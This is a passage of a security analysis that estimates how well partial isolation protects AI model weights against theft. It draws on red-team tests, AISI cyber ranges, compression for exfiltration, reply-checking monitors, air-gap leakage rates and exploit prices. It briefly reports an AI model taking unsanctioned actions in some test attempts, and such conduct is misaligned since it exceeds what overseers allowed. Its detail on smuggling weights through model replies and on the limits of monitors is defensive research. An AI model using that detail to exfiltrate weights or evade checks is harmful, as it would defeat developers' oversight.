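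None of these times came from attacks on the system. Some inputs have sources, such as the 5.8 days between a vulnerability's announcement and the appearance of an exploit. But McQueen and colleagues chose the one-day figure "somewhat arbitrarily", and one team member judged which skill level could exploit each of 20 sample vulnerabilities. The inputs have also aged. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt later produced a version specifically for industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*. For an analyst comparing a gateway with an air gap, the method of adding up the stages of each route and looking for the quickest one is more durable than the inputs.

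### A test that varied isolation

Direct tests of isolation are rare. In spring 2020 Illumio, which sells software for dividing up networks, paid the security firm Bishop Fox to run one. Bishop Fox's *Efficacy of Micro-Segmentation* (2020) describes the design and results in enough detail to check them. Micro-segmentation means controlling which individual machines on a network may connect to each other, so that an intruder on one cannot move freely to the rest.

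Illumio built a network of about 100 servers in a commercial cloud and hid a database of fake personal records on one of them. The testers started on a server that anyone on the internet could reach and were timed until they extracted the records. They did not know which rules were in force in the segmented rounds. Between rounds, Illumio destroyed the network and rebuilt it with new addresses.

| Network | Hours to the records | Multiple of flat network | Connections attempted | Share blocked |
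|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: every server can reach every other | 0.5 | 1 | 13.4 million | 0% |
| Development and production servers separated | 1.5 | 3 | 7.7 million | 0.2% |
| Each application also separated | 2.25 | 4.5 | 11.9 million | 0.5% |
| Each layer of each application also separated | 4.75 | 9.5 | 0.19 million | 97% |

As expected, the testers took longer under stricter rules, and the strictest rules multiplied the time by 9.5, from 0.5 to 4.75 hours. The report's summary gives this as "950% more" time, but the increase is 850%. The last column may matter as much as the hours. The strictest rules blocked almost every connection the testers tried, so a defender watching for blocked connections would have had many chances to notice them.

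The half hour for the flat network comes from a second run. The testers needed four hours the first time they faced the same design, so experience made an eightfold difference, almost as much as the strictest segmentation. Bishop Fox used the second run as the baseline, which is reasonable because the testers knew the environment by the later rounds. Compared with the first run, the strictest network took only 19% longer. The testers attacked each segmented design only once at this size, so the results don't show how much the times would vary by chance.

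Illumio (2020) announced that segmentation slowed attackers "by up to 22X". That figure compares a flat network of 100 servers with a segmented network of 1,000. There was no flat network of 1,000 for comparison, so the effect of isolation can't be separated from the effect of size. The figure also uses a time of 11 hours for the segmented network, although the testers ran their scans in parallel and finished in 1 hour 51 minutes. Bishop Fox got 11 hours by adding up the scans as if they had run one after another, to match the earlier rounds. The actual time was 3.7 times that of the flat network and shorter than the 2.25 hours the testers had needed on the smaller network under the same rules.

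By this stage they had also started reading the firewall rules stored on each server they entered, and those rules showed which machines they could reach next. A gateway's configuration might help an intruder in the same way.

The set-up was artificial in other ways. Nobody tried to stop the testers. The same login gave full control of every server, so most of the measured time went on searching. On a real network the testers would probably also have had to steal separate credentials, which could make segmentation more effective than it was here. *Implementing Micro-Segmentation in a Legacy Enterprise Lab Network* uses a similar design, comparing a flat network with two segmented versions of a lab that models an older company system.

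Whether a few extra hours are worth anything depends on the defender. Suppose that the time to reach the records and the time to detection both follow exponential distributions, and that detection ends the attack. The attacker's chance of getting there first is then:

P(reach before detection) = mean detection time / (mean detection time + mean attack time)

If the defender takes 24 hours on average to detect the attacker, the attacker succeeds 98% of the time on the flat network and 83% of the time on the strictest one. If detection takes two hours on average, those rates are 80% and 30%. The same measured delay therefore cuts the risk by 15 percentage points when detection is slow and by 50 when it is fast. Detection times will also differ between designs, since a gateway gives staff one obvious place to watch.

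Bishop Fox's results support the claim that dividing a network slows an intruder. But its testers obtained the records in every round, and no round used an air gap, so an analyst cannot calculate from the results what share of an air gap's protection a divided network retains.

### Teams that run out of time

Many teams testing the air-gapped copy will never finish. A team that fails in four weeks has shown only that it needs more than four weeks, a result statisticians call censored. Leaving out such results, or counting them as successes at four weeks, makes the system look weaker than it is, while counting them as proof of safety makes it look stronger.

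Suppose five teams each attack the gateway design for up to 28 days. Three succeed, on days 6, 10 and 18, and the other two run out of time. Together they spent 6 + 10 + 18 + 28 + 28 = 90 days attacking and succeeded three times, so if the breach rate is constant, the best estimate of the mean time to breach is 90/3, or 30 days. Averaging only the three successes gives 11.3 days, little more than a third of that, because it omits the 56 days the other two teams spent attacking.

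Now suppose five more teams attack the air-gapped copy and none succeeds in 28 days. That makes 140 team-days with no breach, which sounds reassuring. At 95% confidence, though, all it shows is that the mean time is longer than about 47 days:

140 / 3.0 ≈ 47

(The 3.0 is −ln 0.05: if 3.0 breaches were expected, the chance of seeing none would be 5%.) A team that takes 47 days on average to get in would almost certainly succeed within a year. Five failed attempts of four weeks each are therefore compatible with an air gap that hardly lowers the risk over a year.

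Supporting a strong claim takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that a team working all year has no more than a 50% chance of success, the developer would need about four team-years of attacks without a success. To show that the chance is no more than 10%, it would need about 28. Few organisations are likely to pay for that, and the system would change long before the testing ended.

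Counting attempts instead of days leads to the same difficulty. If an attack has probability p of success, the chance that ten independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest success rate that still fits the evidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

A system that survives ten attempts could still fall to about one attempt in four. Lowering the upper limit on that success rate to 5% takes 59 failed attempts in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

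Testing with only ten teams per design can leave the retained share very uncertain. If ten out of ten teams succeed against the connected copy, three out of ten against the gateway and none out of ten against the air gap, the gateway appears to keep (1.0 − 0.3) / (1.0 − 0) = 70% of the air gap's protection. But three successes in ten fit any true rate between about 7% and 65%, so the retained share could be anywhere from 35% to 93%, even if the other two results were exact. The test would not reliably show that the gateway was worse than the air gap, because a split of three to none would occur by chance about one time in five if the two designs were equally strong.

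### AI systems as repeatable red teams

AI systems could make large numbers of attempts affordable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models attack simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten.

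The newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts and the older one in three of ten, but these samples are too small to establish an improvement. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small groups, chance alone would divide the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version would have needed nine successes out of ten for the difference to pass the usual 5% threshold. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60%, AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each version.

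Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the OpenAI model's score on the same range as two out of ten, while AISI reported three out of ten in May. Such scores move easily, and a difference of one success is too small to interpret.

Counting completed steps gives more information than recording only success or failure, because it uses the unfinished attempts. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the steps are not equally hard, and a thief who completes 31 of them still hasn't obtained the weights. AISI also plotted progress against the number of tokens each model had used, up to 100 million. Token use is close to the measure of effort that Olovsson and colleagues were looking for. An unfinished attempt that stops at the token limit is censored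 in the same way as a red team's attempt that hasn't succeeded when its four-week contract ends.

The main advantage of using a model to test isolation is that a fresh copy retains nothing from the last round. Bishop Fox's testers cut their time from four hours to half an hour by learning the environment, but a developer could run the same model against all three designs, dozens of times each, without such learning skewing the results. AISI's published comparisons vary the model, not the isolation. Using a range to test isolation would require building three versions of it. The air-gapped version would also need simulated staff to carry drives across, and the result would depend heavily on how careful they were.

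Repeated runs of one model are not fully independent, because every copy has the same knowledge and blind spots. Ten failed runs may therefore provide little more evidence than one long failed run. Using several models would help. Testers also have to check that each success came through the barrier they meant to test, because AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 attempts in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

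AISI's ranges are also much easier to attack than a site that holds frontier weights. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so the results don't show how long it would take to get in from outside. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution that its evidence does not show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems".

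The attacker in these tests is also improving quickly. No model had completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on an industrial control system, until the newer Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts in May. AISI cites results in which the length of software tasks AI models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. If that continued for a year, the length would grow about sevenfold. A time measured with today's model would then be a poor guide to the last months of a one-year estimate, and the developer would have to repeat the test with each new generation.

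### What an ordinary team's time implies about OC5

Commercial testers resemble the middle tiers of RAND's scale far more than the top one. Five people working for four weeks put in about 100 working days. An OC4 operation, with 100 people for a year, has roughly 22,000, and an OC5 operation has at least 20 times that. Multiplying the testers' effort to match doesn't account for the stronger attacker's different methods. If the testers failed because they had no zero-day for the gateway, an OC5 team that already had one might need only an afternoon. That team may also have spent years preparing before the timed period would begin, for example by placing an employee or tampering with a supplier's products.

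If an ordinary red team reaches the weights, an OC5 team almost certainly could too, at least until the developer repairs the weakness. But the developer learns very little about OC5 from an ordinary team's failure.

The comparison between designs doesn't carry over to OC5 either. Without special arrangements, testers can't lawfully bribe or blackmail employees, break into buildings or tamper with suppliers' products. Even in the Chalmers pilot, Olovsson and colleagues had to rule out some kinds of breach because other people were using the network. The forbidden methods work about as well against an air gap as against a gateway, so a test that leaves them out tends to exaggerate the air gap's advantage over partial isolation.

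For example, testers might get through the gateway in 20 days but make no progress against the air gap after 28 days. An OC5 operation could also use the gateway, and it might have a corrupt technician who could reach the weights in either design within six months. The testers would report a large difference between the designs, even though both would fail against OC5 within a year.

Elapsed time can also make a patient attacker look less capable than a hurried one. Testers on a fixed contract have reason to hurry, while a state operation may wait for months to avoid discovery. The state operation could take longer than the testers to reach the weights and still be far more likely to succeed.

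An analyst can still use ordinary red-team results to set a minimum for OC5 risk. If commercial testers have a 60% chance of getting through the gateway within a year, the OC5 figure should be at least 60%. That can be enough to reject a design, but it doesn't show what share of the air gap's protection the gateway keeps. Suppose the connected system is certain to be breached and the testers never get past the air gap. The true OC5 risk could then be 60% for both isolated designs, in which case the gateway keeps all of the air gap's protection. It could also be 100% for the gateway and much less for the air gap, in which case the gateway keeps none.

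## Calculating how long the data take to leave

The transfer stage of time-to-exfiltrate needs no red team, because an analyst can calculate it from two numbers:

transfer time = size / usable rate

A terabyte is 8 × 10^12 bits, so sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second link takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table compares the terabyte with two smaller things an attacker might want.

| Rate | 1 TB of weights | 1 MB document | 256-bit encryption key |
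|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 0.008 seconds | Under a microsecond |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 8 seconds | Under a millisecond |
| 1 kbit/s | 254 years | 2.2 hours | About a quarter of a second |
| 1 bit/s | 254,000 years | 93 days | 4.3 minutes |

The usable rate in this division is an estimate. Legitimate traffic takes up part of any link, and an attacker who fills the rest may attract attention. In the running example, an attacker who could use only a tenth of the gateway's 1 Mbit/s maximum would need 926 days, about two and a half times the one-year period.

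The same formula gives the lowest rate at which the theft can succeed. Moving a terabyte in a year takes an average of about 254 kbit/s, a quarter of the gateway's capacity around the clock. If the attacker spends the first six months reaching the weights, the required rate doubles to half the capacity. A slower transfer won't finish within the year even if nobody notices it, but if the transfer is faster, the cap helps only if someone detects it and stops it.

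### Large files and small secrets

No practical bandwidth cap can stop an encryption key from leaving, since even a 1 kbit/s link would transmit one in about a quarter of a second. The same gateway can therefore keep much of the air gap's protection for the weights but almost none for the keys.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who has already copied an encrypted backup of the weights needs only the key to read it. The large file then never has to cross the gateway, so a cap on outgoing data may not protect the weights. Before counting the cap as protection, an analyst should find out where encrypted copies are stored and which machines hold their keys.

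Research ideas are also small. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), RAND's follow-up to its work on weights, warns that the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems have no natural "size defense". According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some of these insights fit into a few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Others are whole training systems of tens of thousands of lines, but even 50,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, come to only 2 megabytes, which would pass through the gateway in 16 seconds.

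Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

An air gap also does less to protect ideas, because researchers still remember them when they go home. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated human intelligence methods as highly feasible for attackers at every tier from OC1 to OC5. To protect against OC5, the report calls for complete network isolation along with travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and on-site living quarters. If a developer adopts only the isolation, the air gap may reduce the risk too little to allow a reliable estimate of the share of its protection that partial isolation retains.

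### Adding the chance of detection

A transfer that takes three months gives the defender three months to notice it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this into a simple model. Their attacker already controls a server that holds unencrypted weights but cannot carry a drive out of the building. The weights have to leave within the model's ordinary replies, which go to user accounts that the attacker controls. The number of days needed is:

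T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction of that size left after compression. E is the number of bits that each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of those bits that the attacker can use. If the defender has a fixed chance p of detecting the theft on any given day, the chance that the transfer finishes first is:

P(success) = (1 − p)^T

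For a model compressed 32 times, the formula works only if c is the fraction 1/32, which is the value in the paper's list of inputs. The paper describes c as the "multiplicative reduction" in size, which could suggest entering 32 instead, and that would make the answer 1,024 times too long.

Brown and colleagues based their inputs roughly on GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights of 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. They allow the attacker up to 200,000 accounts and up to 10% of the output. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the formula gives 6,000 days for the full model and 188 days for one compressed to 1/32 of its size. Adding one image per account per day cuts these times to 118 days and under four days. With half an hour each of audio and video as well, the full model would take less than four hours. Both the account number and the 10% are upper limits, so these times are closer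 to the attacker's best case than to a typical one.

File size affects the chance of success by changing T, the transfer time. If p, the daily chance of detection, is 1%, a 100-day transfer succeeds 37% of the time. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size cuts the transfer to 6.25 days and raises the chance of success to 94%. Brown and colleagues use a lower p of 0.1%, which they call "highly situational". At that rate, the 100-day transfer succeeds 90% of the time, and compression adds only nine percentage points.

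The choice of p therefore matters at least as much as the arithmetic, but the paper doesn't measure p. The formula also depends on two assumptions about detection that may be wrong.

The calculation assumes that p, the daily chance of detection, stays the same however much data the attacker sends, a limitation that Brown and colleagues acknowledge. If doubling the rate also doubled p, 50 days at 2% would give almost the same overall chance of detection as 100 days at 1%, and the attacker would gain nothing by sending data faster. Compression would still help the attacker, because it reduces the total amount of data that has to leave.

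The formula also assumes that each day gives the defender a fresh chance of detecting the transfer. But a monitoring system that misses a transfer on Monday may miss it on Tuesday for the same reason. If there is an even chance that the system can never detect this kind of transfer and an even chance that it detects it with a probability of 2% a day, the average probability on the first day is still 1%. The attacker's chance of lasting 100 days, however, is 57%, compared with 37% under the formula. Long transfers are therefore safer for a well-hidden attacker than the formula implies.

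### How small the weights can get

The argument that a model could be stolen quickly depends on compression. Developers already compress models to run them cheaply, but their compressed versions have to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training, so Brown and colleagues expected much stronger compression to be possible. In their abstract, they claim a reduction of 16 to 100 times "with minimal trade-offs".

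The best evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion weights. After compression to 1.15 bits per weight and retraining, it scored 54.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, down from 56.5. The paper's figure for this compression is 16-fold, but 16 bits divided by 1.15 is about 14. A version about 28 times smaller than the original scored 48.4. Random weights that received the same retraining scored 25.6, about as well as guessing, so the compressed files had kept most of the model's knowledge.

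The results for a larger model were weaker. Qwen2-7B's score dropped from 70.5 to 48.5 when Brown and colleagues compressed it to about 1.5 bits per weight, making it 10 or 11 times smaller. At 3 bits, or about five times smaller, it scored 65.5. They retrained this model on only 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so a thief who retrained it for longer might recover more of the lost score. They based the paper's highest compression figure, 160 times for a model with 70 billion weights, on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not run full tests of that model's abilities.

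None of these experiments used a frontier model, but the paper offers some evidence that larger models compress more easily. That makes 14 times a reasonable value to test in the running example, but not an upper limit.

How much the model can be compressed also depends on its starting format. The ratios assume 16 bits per weight, but a developer may already store the model in a smaller form. If the terabyte in the running example uses 4 bits per weight, going down to 1.15 bits makes it only about 3.5 times smaller. The table shows what each case would mean for an attacker who has reached the weights and can use the gateway's full capacity.

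| Copy to be stolen | Days at 1 Mbit/s | Success if p = 0.1% | Success if p = 1% | Success if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full terabyte | 93 | 91% | 39% | Under 0.01% |
| 3.5 times smaller | 27 | 97% | 77% | 6% |
| 14 times smaller | 6.7 | 99% | 94% | 50% |

In the connected design, the transfer would take hours and almost always succeed, while an air gap would let nothing out over the network. If the network is the only exit, the share of the air gap's protection that the gateway keeps is therefore 100% minus the success rate in the table. With a 1% daily chance of detection, the gateway keeps 61% of that protection for the full terabyte and 6% for the copy that is 14 times smaller. With a 10% daily chance, it keeps nearly all of it for the full terabyte and about half for the smaller copy. These figures cover only the transfer, and the full residual risk also includes the chance of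 reaching the weights.

Brown and colleagues tested ways to make the weights harder to steal. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress, which would add less than a day to the 6.7-day transfer. They favour a hidden watermark that records where and when a copy was in use. It survived ordinary retraining, though they didn't test it against deliberate removal. The watermark could help trace a stolen model, but it doesn't change the residual risk, because the attacker already has the weights.

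### Checking the model's replies

A developer can also reduce the usable rate without lowering the cap, by limiting how much stolen data the replies can carry. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, trusted server rerun a random sample of the model's logged replies with the same random numbers as the original run. An untampered reply should match its rerun except for small differences caused by hardware rounding, so attackers who want to go unnoticed have to stay within those differences.

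Checking a modest number of replies can be enough. If 1% of replies carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 12,460 has a 99% chance of including at least 100.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the idea on four openly available models, with 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, they calculate that undetected replies could carry less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so they claim theft would take more than 200 times as long.

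Two details in the paper need correcting before anyone uses the result. One is the false-positive rate, the share of honest tokens that the check flags. The abstract gives it as below 10^-2, or 1%, but the introduction gives 10^-2 percent, or 0.01%. For 500-token replies, a rate of 1% would mean about five false alarms per reply, and 0.01% would mean one in every 20 replies. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites the rate as 10^-4, which agrees with the introduction.

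The other is the unit in the introduction's example, where a 1-terabyte model leaves in about one day over "1000Gb" of daily traffic and the check extends this to more than 200 days. "Gb" normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is 125 gigabytes, so the theft would take eight days without the check and more than 1,600 with it. Rinberg and colleagues assume a terabyte of text per day elsewhere in the paper, so they probably meant gigabytes. The 200-fold slowdown is the same either way.

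That slowdown may still overstate the benefit because the baseline, as Cankaya and colleagues explain, is an attacker who fills every token with about 17 bits of stolen data. Such replies would be gibberish, and a much simpler filter could catch them. The attacker in Brown and colleagues' model uses at most 10% of the text. Converting both papers' figures to bits per word suggests that the check would slow that attacker by a factor of roughly 40, still a large improvement.

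The result also depends on several trust assumptions:

- The checking server runs its code faithfully and gives the attacker no exit of its own.
- The logs record every reply exactly as it left, and nobody can alter them afterwards.
- The attacker can neither predict nor influence which replies the server will check.
- The attacker cannot choose the random numbers that the model uses.
- The weights have no other way out, such as physical theft or the timing of the replies.

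A criminal group that has broken into one model server might well be unable to defeat the logging and the checking server too, but an OC5 operation has the staff and time to attack all three. Rinberg and colleagues present the scheme mainly as a step from SL3 to SL4, and as one defence among many.

Checking also works poorly on its own at a very large site. Cankaya and colleagues calculate the worst case for 200,000 processors that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. If the attacker controlled every reply, about 0.1 bits of data per token would still get through the check. In total, that is 40 Mbit/s, enough to move a terabyte in under three days.

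A cap and a check together are much stronger than either alone. If attackers could use only 0.5% of the gateway's 1 Mbit/s, or 5 kbit/s, the full terabyte would take 51 years to leave. A copy 14 times smaller would take 3.6 years, still well beyond the one-year period. By then the model may be out of date, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest that such a slow theft might no longer be worth completing.

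### What can leave an air-gapped system

Air-gapped machines can leak data through physical signals. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists rates that researchers have achieved in experiments. The slowest is 1 to 8 bits per hour and the fastest is 1,000 bits per second. The paper's own result is 0.2 to 1 bit per second.

At the fastest of these rates, a terabyte would take 254 years to leave. Compressing it 14 times would reduce that to 18 years, and even with the untested 160-fold compression it would take about 19 months. An analyst can therefore leave physical signals out of the estimate for the weights, unless someone demonstrates a much higher rate. Leaving them out removes one exit from each design in the earlier count of complete routes. With ten ways in, the gateway design then has 30 routes instead of 40, and the air gap has 20 instead of 30.

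A 256-bit key, by contrast, takes just over four minutes to send at 1 bit per second and 11 days at 1 bit per hour. Choi and colleagues say that their method suits short, valuable secrets rather than bulk data. An air gap reduces the risk to keys by removing the easy ways to send them out, but it doesn't make the transfer too slow to matter.

Carrying out storage media is by far the fastest way to get data across an air gap. A 1-terabyte drive that leaves the building once a week has an average rate of about 13 Mbit/s, 13 times the gateway's cap. Against an attacker who controls the person carrying the drive, the gateway design may keep nearly all of the air gap's protection, because it only adds a slower exit than the one the attacker already has. An attacker with nobody inside may have only the gateway, so the difference between the designs is much greater in that case.

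A drive's capacity limits how much data can leave on each trip, much as a cap limits what leaves through the gateway. If staff could use only 16-gigabyte drives and took one out each week, removing the full terabyte would take 63 trips, or more than a year. A copy 14 times smaller would take five trips. Capping the gateway while letting staff carry drives of any size restricts only the slower of the two exits.

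### Caps that a working service can tolerate

Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that the company limits its outbound traffic. They cite its May 2025 announcement that it was activating its AI Safety Level 3 protections, but give no figure for the limit. To use such a limit in an estimate, an analyst needs to know the rate, whether software can change it, and whether it covers every route from the machines that hold the weights.

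The lowest workable rate depends on what the service sends to its users. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user of a text-only service receives 240,000 bits a day. The gateway's 1 Mbit/s could then serve about 360,000 people, if demand were spread evenly over the day and the replies carried no extra formatting. With images, voice and half an hour of video, each user would receive over 9 billion bits a day, and the same gateway could serve nine people.

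A public service with 100 million text users, the number Brown and colleagues assume, would need an average of about 278 Mbit/s. An attacker using all of that bandwidth could remove a terabyte in eight hours, and one using a tenth of it could do so in a little over three days. A theft of that size might finish before anyone had investigated the first alert.

These numbers may help explain why RAND's interviewees disagreed so sharply about output limits. A laboratory that keeps a model for its own researchers could easily accept a cap of 1 Mbit/s. The same cap would shut down a popular video service, and a cap high enough for that service would barely slow a thief. RAND argues that the size of frontier models makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent, but this holds only while the cap is low compared with that size.

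Brown and colleagues describe a strict upload limit as one of the most straightforward and effective defences, and credit Greenblatt with a 2024 proposal to compress the model's replies so that the limit can be lower. They also suggest keeping the language model on separate machines from the systems that turn its output into speech or pictures. Only text would then have to leave the machines that hold the weights, so developers could set a tight limit there even if the service as a whole sends out video.

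The cap also has to apply to all copies of the model combined. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each of 10,000 servers. If the developer in the running example ran ten copies behind ten separate gateways, an attacker who reached all of them could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in nine days instead of 93, without exceeding any gateway's limit.

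## Estimating what the attack costs

An ordinary red team's failure says little about OC5, but an analyst can still estimate what an attack would cost and compare the result with each attacker's budget. A thief needs only one complete route to the weights, so the price to look for is that of the cheapest one:

cost of defeating a design = lowest total cost among its complete routes

The total cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its steps. If an attempt can fail, the analyst divides its cost by its chance of success. A $1 million attempt that works one time in four costs an average of $4 million per theft, if the attacker can keep trying and the attempts are independent.

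The table applies this to the running example with invented prices.

| Route | Connected | Gateway | Air gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over the network | $300,000 | $5.3 million | Closed |
| Through an employee who carries out a drive | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Cheapest | $300,000 | $2 million | $2 million |

The gateway adds $5 million to the cost of an attack over the network, but an attacker can avoid that cost by paying an employee. Both isolated designs therefore cost $2 million to defeat, and by this measure the gateway keeps all of the air gap's protection. If stricter control of staff and drives raised the cost of the employee route to $20 million, the gateway design would cost $5.3 million to defeat and the air gap $20 million. The air gap's advantage over the gateway thus depends on how well the developer guards the routes both designs share.

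### Security as a market price

Cryptographers judge a cipher partly by what an adversary would have to spend to break it with the cheapest tools and best known methods. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed the same test for software. A program's "cost to break" is the least that anyone could expect to spend on finding a flaw in it and turning it into a working attack.

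Schechter proposes measuring this cost by offering rewards. If a tester sells a working exploit for $50,000, a criminal could have bought it for the same amount, so the cost to break is at most $50,000. To find a lower limit, the developer offers a fixed reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. The developer can then claim that a break costs at least as much as the reward. Starting with a low reward and raising it over time avoids overpaying for vulnerabilities that are easy to find.

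A developer could offer a reward for breaking its gateway, but an unclaimed reward would give only a weak lower limit on the cost of an attack. If nobody claims $500,000, that shows only that nobody who knew of the offer, had access to the device and was free to accept the money was able and willing to break the gateway for that amount. Many of the people most able to break it may work for governments and so not be free to accept. The reward also covers only technical flaws, so it doesn't measure the cost of bribing an employee.

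Sale prices can mislead in the other direction. Schechter later used the term "market price of vulnerability", and Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) applied it to a Windows flaw that had caused widespread trouble. Russian sellers offered the exploit to anyone for $4,000. Because a seller can spread the development cost over many customers, the price of one copy may be far below the cost of finding the flaw.

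### What the published prices are worth

Exploit brokers, who buy zero-days from researchers and sell them mostly to governments, publish the best-known prices. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for the Chrome browser, according to SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* still relied on Crowdfense's 2024 programme when it surveyed public price lists in early 2026.

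Exploit brokers' advertised prices are maximum offers, and actual payments may be much lower. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, rates brokers' price lists as much less reliable than court records and leaked invoices, and estimates that brokers have paid 30 to 70% of their advertised maximum. The lists can also be too low. According to SecurityWeek, the Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits, and its chief executive said that rivals probably paid more than their outdated lists showed.

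One recent criminal case shows how widely prices for the same tools can vary. Peter Williams, a general manager at a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight exploit components between 2022 and August 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *U.S. Defense Contractor Faces 87 Months in Prison for Selling Secrets* (2026). He sold them to a Russian broker. The court ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, while the US attorney put the sale at "up to $4 million". Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) gives the employer's estimated loss as $35 million. Per component, these figures come to about $160,000, up to $500,000, and about $4.4 million.

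Comparing the lowest of these with Operation Zero's $20 million offer doesn't show how large a discount brokers get, because the offer was for a complete chain of phone exploits and Williams sold components. The anonymous compilation cites this comparison as proof that brokers pay less than they advertise.

Prices for virtual machine escapes are more relevant to a gateway. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that operators use to isolate a risky program from everything else on the same hardware. If the gateway reads outside requests inside a virtual machine, an attacker who takes over the program that reads them still has to escape. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, the open-source software that runs virtual machines on Linux, according to SecurityWeek. In 2019 the broker Zerodium raised its maximum for an escape from VMware's ESXi twice, from $100,000 to $200,000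 and then to $500,000. Its chief executive said that the company wanted to draw more researchers to the product and that government customers needed such exploits, so the fivefold rise doesn't show that ESXi had become five times harder to break.

Escaping the virtual machine is also only one step in an attack. In July 2026, a vulnerability advisory from the Zero Day Initiative described an ESXi flaw that attackers can exploit only after gaining high privileges inside the virtual machine. The analyst has to add the cost of gaining those privileges to the cost of the escape.

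Phone exploit prices are probably a poor guide to the price of a gateway exploit. TrendAI found that an older Chinese buying programme paid much less for flaws in edge devices, such as gateways, which sit between a network and the outside, than for exploits against users' own machines. If the developer buys a common gateway model, an exploit for it may cost far less than the millions that brokers offer for an iPhone exploit.

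### Staff time and recruiting an insider

An attacker can also develop an exploit in-house. The best historical data come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND study of more than 200 exploits that a private research group built between 2002 and 2016. After finding a vulnerability, the group took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit. It finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days, and only 10% took more than 90 days.

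At an assumed $200,000 a year, 22 days of one researcher's time costs about $12,000. This leaves out the search for the vulnerability, which the data did not record. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that the search usually takes longer. The estimate also leaves out test equipment and the work of maintaining the exploit as the software changes. Even so, Ablon and Bogart concluded that labour accounts for less than half of an exploit's price, and that most of the rest reflects its value to buyers and the shortage of supply. An attacker with skilled staff may therefore spend much less than the market price.

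There is no standard price for recruiting an insider. In the Williams case, a senior manager betrayed his employer for between $1.3 million and $4 million, which is above OC3's budget but well within OC4's. This is only one data point, and another employee might ask for ten times as much or do it for nothing.

### The gateway's barrier against each budget

Suppose passing the gateway's extra barrier costs $5 million. That is five times OC3's budget, half of OC4's and 0.5% of OC5's. The barrier would keep a crime syndicate (OC3) off the network route, force an OC4 operation to cut back elsewhere and barely affect a top state programme (OC5).

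Five million dollars is a high price by the standards above, 20 times the most Google pays for a KVM escape. To justify that figure, a developer would need several independent barriers, or a device so unusual that nobody has an exploit for it ready to sell.

The analyst also has to decide whether the budgets include salaries. OC4 has $10 million for 100 people, or $100,000 each. If their pay comes out of that sum, spending half on the gateway would leave $50,000 per person for a year's work, and the operation might not be possible. If the state pays them from another account, the whole $10 million is available for tools.

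Residual risk is a probability, but comparing a single cost with a single budget gives only a yes or a no. Using a range of costs helps turn that comparison into a probability. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that defeating the barrier costs between $1 million and $25 million, with a median of $5 million, and uses a lognormal distribution, which makes a cost five times the median as likely as one a fifth of it. OC3 then has a 5% chance of being able to afford the attack, OC4 has a 76% chance, and OC5 can almost certainly afford it.

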